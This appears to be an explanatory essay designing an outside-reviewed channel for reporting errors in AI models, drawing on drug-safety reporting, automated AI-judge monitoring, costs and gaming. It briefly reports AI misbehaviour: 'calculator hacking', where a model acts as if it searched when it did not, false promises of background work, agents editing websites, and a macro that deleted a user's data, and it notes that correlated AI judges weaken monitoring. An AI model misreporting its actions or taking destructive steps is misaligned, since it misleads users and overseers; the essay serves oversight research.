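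A developer could also give up control of the reward money. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an outside organisation that would judge jailbreaks and pay for them from a fund supported by several developers. No single company could then punish a critic by withholding a reward, although the developers could still shrink the fund if they found the organisation's verdicts too uncomfortable. ERROR doesn't have that problem, because a university funds it rather than the researchers whose papers it checks.

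## A worked design for a developer's expert error channel

Suppose a large AI developer opens a channel for people who find errors in its released models, and hires outside specialists to rule on the reports. The channel receives 600 reports in one month. All figures in this example are illustrative. Each deadline counts from the day a report arrives, so a delay at one step does not push back later deadlines.

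| Step | Who acts | Deadline | Reports closed | Reports left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log the report and send a case number | Software | Same day | 0 | 600 |
| Merge duplicates | Developer's staff | 2 business days | 240 | 360 |
| Reproduce the error | Developer's engineers | 5 business days | 180 | 180 |
| Rule on the answer | Outside specialists | 10 business days | 120 | 60 |
| Add a temporary fix, or refuse in writing | Developer's engineers | 15 business days | – | 60 |
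| Finish the lasting repair and retest | Developer's engineers | 60 business days | – | – |

A report that someone may get hurt skips the queue. A specialist reads it within one business day, and the developer adds a warning or filter by the next business day.

The form has fields for a link to the conversation, the correct answer with a source, and any test results. Another field records whether the reporter has already made the error public. Longpre and colleagues found that people who handle reports need to know this to set priorities, but only two of the 12 systems they surveyed collected this information.

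Staff merge the 240 duplicate reports into existing cases, which the reporters can follow and add evidence to. Engineers then run each remaining prompt 150 times, which is usually enough to reveal a flaw that appears in only 2% of runs. They can't rerun an agent's actions on a live website, so they check the logs for those reports instead. The 180 reports that nobody can reproduce stay on file for six months, and staff reopen one if a similar report arrives.

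Specialists spend 45 minutes on each of the remaining 180 reports, or 135 hours in total. That is less than one full-time job, but nobody can judge drug doses for children, court citations and proofs equally well, so the developer needs a panel of part-time specialists. The panel confirms 60 errors. In the other 120 cases, the reporter used an outdated source, raised a question on which experts disagree, or was wrong.

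The developer publishes a correction notice within 15 business days for each confirmed error, with the finder's name if the finder agrees. If it decides not to repair an error, it publishes its reasons. It also publishes monthly totals of the reports it closed at each step.

### Appeals and performance figures

A reporter can appeal once, within 30 days, against any decision that a report is a duplicate, that nobody can reproduce the error, that the answer is right, or that the error isn't worth fixing. Two specialists who haven't seen the first ruling decide the appeal within ten business days. Suppose 30 people appeal and six succeed, bringing the month's total to 66 confirmed errors. A reporter who loses can still publish the whole exchange, unless doing so would help attackers.

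The developer publishes four figures that show whether the channel works:

| Figure | How to measure it | Illustrative result |
|---|---|---|
| Planted errors caught | An outside auditor slips 50 reports of known errors into the queue over three months | 40 of 50 (80%, 95% interval 67–89%) |
| Time to decision | Share of all reports decided on time, plus the age of the oldest open case | 93%, 31 days |
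| Time to fix | Days from the report to a successful retest, with unrepaired errors listed separately | Median 24 days, 9 unrepaired |
| Recurrence | Share of earlier repairs that fail again in the current version | 6 of 200 (3%) |

The specialists confirmed 60 errors. If the channel catches 80% of valid reports, it received about 75, so the staff and specialists wrongly closed about 15, though the true number could be anywhere from 8 to 30. Appeals recovered six of these reports. The auditor should also plant some convincing reports of errors that don't exist, because a panel that confirmed every report would catch every real error.

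Time to decision needs to include open cases, or the panel could look fast by leaving the difficult ones undecided. Rerunning the regression tests on every new version measures recurrence.

### Who may report, who decides and when to publish

The developer could accept reports from everyone or only from accredited experts. Under open reporting, European drug regulators' database of suspected side effects has grown mainly through non-serious reports from people who are not health professionals, after legal changes took effect in 2012, according to *Patterns of Spontaneous Adverse Drug Reaction Reporting in Germany*. An AI developer that accepts reports from everyone should likewise expect many minor reports from non-experts, and its specialists have limited time to review them.

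Requiring accreditation would keep out too many useful people, though. The moderator of the German wiki had no credentials in AI safety, and a parent may be the only person who sees what a chatbot said about a child's dose. It makes more sense to let anyone report and to prioritize reports from verified professionals about their own field.

The developer must also decide when to make a report public. Only about 75 of this month's 360 distinct reports were right, so publishing each one on arrival would be fast but would mostly show readers false alarms. The developer's own list should therefore start with confirmed errors. Reporters don't have to wait for that list. For example, a pharmacist with 120 saved conversations and a formulary can warn colleagues the same day.

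In-house staff have the logs but also a conflict of interest, and which matters more depends on the type of error:

| | Medical errors | Agent misconduct | Findings that could aid attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | Anyone, with verified professionals first | Anyone, including people without an account | Anyone, through a separate secure form |
| Who decides | Outside specialists | Outside reviewers with access to the logs | The developer's security team, with appeal to an outside body sworn to secrecy |
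| When the public hears | Reporter at once, developer after the ruling | First notice within 12 business days, causes later | General description after the repair or 90 days, whichever is sooner |

Agent misconduct needs a notice in two parts because finding the cause can take months. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a paper by the industry body Frontier Model Forum, warns that deadlines produce unreliable reports if they assume that a company has already found the cause. This justifies postponing the explanation, but the company can still promptly say which websites its agents changed.

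Findings that could aid attackers need a separate form because a collection of working jailbreaks is worth stealing. The developer should also warn its competitors about these findings. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, already share them under an agreement that members of the Frontier Model Forum signed in March 2025. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats and dangerous capabilities, so it probably doesn't cover ordinary errors such as a wrong drug dose.

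### Could automated monitoring replace the experts?

A developer could have AI models read its users' conversations instead of running an expert channel. This is the most serious alternative because the models can read millions of conversations without waiting for anyone to complain.

*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a search by OpenAI in which AI models, called judges, look for conversations where the user's mood gets worse. The judges consider whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might explain the change, rate the severity of the error from 0 to 7, and group similar cases. They read only conversations from users whose settings allow this use.

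Conversations with a worsening mood were about twice as likely to contain a violation of OpenAI's published rules for its models. In one conversation, a user who had felt a strong earthquake asked where it was, and ChatGPT named the wrong earthquake and kept insisting on it. In another, ChatGPT guessed what an ambiguous request meant and wrote an Excel macro that deleted all the user's data.

The judges also noticed some problems that the users had apparently missed. But a user's mood is a weak guide to where errors are. A parent who gets the 660 mg answer in a friendly tone, for example, will probably say thank you. If mood worsens in 5% of conversations, and those conversations are twice as likely as the rest to contain a violation, they contain just under 10% of all violations.

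OpenAI has also sampled conversations without regard to mood. For *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) cut off real conversations after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. AI graders counted instances of 20 kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, and then in real conversations after the newer model's release. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

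The forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rates. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases per 100,000, and the real rate was 35.2. Calculator hacking was also the only significant new misbehaviour that OpenAI knows of in ChatGPT conversations from these releases. Williams and colleagues found that their audit would have caught it before the release of GPT-5.1, where it first appeared. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common flaw.

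The study left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and products that other companies build on OpenAI's models. A hospital doctor who uploads a lab report could fall into two of those groups. A sample of one million conversations would also probably miss a failure that happens once in 10 million.

A developer can monitor more conversations, but the graders also have to recognise the error. The categories OpenAI tracked include sexual content, lying about tools and fabricated facts. None fits well when a model misreads a unit and then calculates correctly.

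Using several AI judges helps less than one might expect, because they tend to make the same mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested leading models from three companies on choosing the better of two answers. The models were 91–93% accurate, but all erred together 7.7 times as often as they would have if their errors were independent. The average correlation between their errors was 0.56. For *n* judges with an average error correlation of *r*, the equivalent number of independent judges is roughly

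*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

which gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. The formula measures how much independent evidence the votes contain, not how often the majority is right. Still, if three models agree that a dose is safe, the developer has much less evidence than three separate opinions would give it. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that more accurate models share more of their errors, so better judges may not solve the problem.

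### What users caught at Anthropic

In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three changes:

| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 |
| A bug that kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 |
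| An instruction to write shorter answers | 16 April | 20 April | 4 |

At first, neither Anthropic's tests nor its staff's use of the product reproduced the problems. The bug had passed human and automated code reviews, and it appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. An unrelated change also hid it in most of the staff's own sessions. Anthropic says it could make the repairs because users sent feedback through the product or posted specific, reproducible examples.

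These reports weren't a quick or complete solution either. Anthropic began investigating them in early March but had trouble distinguishing them from ordinary complaints. A wider set of tests later showed that the instruction to write shorter answers had lowered one score by 3%, so better automated testing could have caught that drop before release.

Privacy can also limit monitoring. Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier group of bugs, in which the company said its privacy practices had made users' reports harder to investigate. Someone who reports an error by sending a link to the conversation can give engineers permission to read it.

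Monitoring and expert reports miss different errors:

| Error | Automated monitoring | Expert reports |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong dose that the user believes | Misses it unless a grader checks the dose | Can catch it if a pharmacist sees the answer |
| A false promise to finish work in the background | Can catch it, often from the user's frustration | Miss most cases, because few people would write a report |
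| An error in a type of account that the developer doesn't monitor | Misses it | Can catch it |
| An agent's edits to an obscure website | Can catch them in the agent's logs | Miss them unless someone notices the edits |
| A mistake that both the AI judges and the experts believe | Misses it | Miss it |

The developer should therefore use both experts and automated graders. Once the pharmacist has explained the confusion over units, engineers can write a grader that recalculates doses and run it on a million conversations to count the cases and find the users who need a warning.

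Outsiders can do a limited version of this themselves. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had newer models write replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The resulting error rates were within about a factor of three of the real ones on average. But the forecasting errors were about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to agents as in the rest, so critics who want to know how often agents misbehave still need the developer's logs.

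### What drug regulators do about missing reports

Drug regulators have relied on voluntary reports for decades, because trials before approval are too small to reveal every side effect, but most side effects are never reported. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that had searched intensively for side effects and then checked how many had been reported. The median share missing was 94%, or about 16 unreported cases for every reported one. Among studies of serious side effects of particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

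Even dramatic harm often goes unreported. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of 674 cases of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Canada's monitoring programme had received reports of only 4% of them. An AI developer should not assume that doctors will report an answer just because it is dangerous.

Regulators get around some of this by looking at the mix of reports as well as the number. In *disproportionality analysis*, one of the methods described in *Leveraging real-world data for safety signal detection and risk management*, they check whether one side effect makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. A developer could do the same with reports about doses:

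| Model version | Reports about units | All reports about doses | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| New version | 30 | 200 | 15% |
| Older versions | 20 | 800 | 2.5% |

The share is six times as high for the new version, which is a good reason to test how it handles units. If users report only 6% of all errors, both numbers in each row shrink proportionally, so the ratio stays the same. The method can therefore find a problem even when most errors go unreported, though it can't show how often the error happens.

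The ratio is misleading if people become more likely to report one kind of error. A newspaper story about pounds and kilograms could easily produce 30 reports about units without any change in the model. *Analysis of the reporting of adverse drug reactions in children and adolescents* lists media attention, new legal requirements and a drug's novelty among the influences on reporting, and notes that researchers can't separate their effects.

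Regulators still make heavy use of these incomplete reports. About two thirds of the major safety actions that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) took in 2009 relied on them, according to *Drug safety assessment in clinical trials*. *Characterization and corroboration of safety signals* (2022) examined 603 possible dangers that the FDA identified from its reporting system between 2008 and 2019. The agency had reached a decision on 413 of them and acted on 322 of those (78%), nearly always by changing the drug's label.

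There was little outside evidence for those actions. In a subset of the signals, the study found 57 that the FDA had resolved and that had relevant published research. That research supported the agency's action in only 17 cases. The FDA may have had unpublished evidence, or it may have acted on weak evidence. Acting early is easier to defend for a label warning than for a ban. An AI developer could post a warning about doses in pounds after a few good reports, and wait for more evidence before retraining the model.

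The developer can run a prompt 150 times to measure how often an error occurs. This is a large advantage over the FDA, which can't test a patient's reaction to a drug that way. But doctors can report drug reactions directly to the FDA, a public authority that doesn't sell the drugs. People who report AI errors should be able to use the same form to send a copy to an outside database, so that the developer doesn't hold the only record.

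Research on reporting adverse drug reactions also suggests how to get more reports. An earlier review, which García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues (2023) set out to update in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals*, found that under-reporting is strongly related to what health professionals know and believe about reporting. Many of the AI researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted did not know that developers' reporting channels existed. A developer could put a "report a professional error" link beside its medical and legal answers, and tell everyone who reports an error what happened to their case.

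### Cost, liability and gaming

The example month would cost about $53,000:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Merging duplicates | 600 reports × 5 minutes × $100 an hour | $5,000 |
| Reproduction | 360 reports × 10 minutes × $100 an hour | $6,000 |
| Specialists' rulings | 135 hours × $150 | $20,250 |
| Appeals | 30 appeals × 2 specialists × 45 minutes × $150 an hour | $6,750 |
| Planted reports | About 17 a month × 45 minutes × $150 an hour | About $1,900 |
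| Payments to finders | 66 confirmed errors × $200 | $13,200 |

That comes to about $640,000 a year, or $800 per confirmed error, which is small for a company with billions in revenue. Several small developers could share one panel. If each repair takes 20 hours of engineering at $150 an hour, 66 repairs would cost $198,000 a month, nearly four times as much as finding the errors. A company might therefore prefer not to hear about errors, which would leave its users getting the wrong doses.

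The budget has to grow with the number of reports. The Frontier Model Forum points out that having a way to receive reports is different from having the capacity to act on them. If reports double and the panel still has 135 hours, half of the reproducible reports will wait until next month, and the backlog will grow every month after that. The developer should commit in advance to adding specialists when it misses its deadlines.

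Legal liability is a harder objection, because a confirmed report could help an injured patient prove negligence. The developer's lawyers might therefore advise against opening the channel. But people already complain through feedback buttons and newspapers, so going without the channel wouldn't keep the company ignorant. A record showing that the developer fixed a dangerous dosing error in two days also looks much better in court than a complaint that nobody read for six months.

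In US federal courts, plaintiffs generally can't use a repair made after an injury to prove negligence. This rule doesn't cover the earlier error report, so a developer that confirms an error and doesn't fix it still faces legal risk. Lawmakers could give some protection to companies that meet published deadlines, but they should not protect a company that confirms a dangerous error and does nothing, because the channel would then give it an easy way to avoid lawsuits.

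Reporters may also abuse the channel. Someone could use AI to find one flaw and submit it as 40 reports, each about a different drug. The developer can prevent most of this by paying once for all errors with the same fix, and only for reports with a complete test record. Organised groups might submit many complaints about a political answer they dislike. The number of complaints shouldn't affect the ruling, and the developer can set priorities by checking its logs for how often the answer occurs.

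The developer has more opportunity to cheat than anyone else, because its staff close 420 of the 600 reports before an outside specialist sees them. Staff could label awkward reports as duplicates, or run the prompts under conditions where the error never appears. An auditor can catch this by rechecking 30 randomly chosen closed reports each month. If staff had wrongly closed 10% of the closed reports, the auditor would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one.
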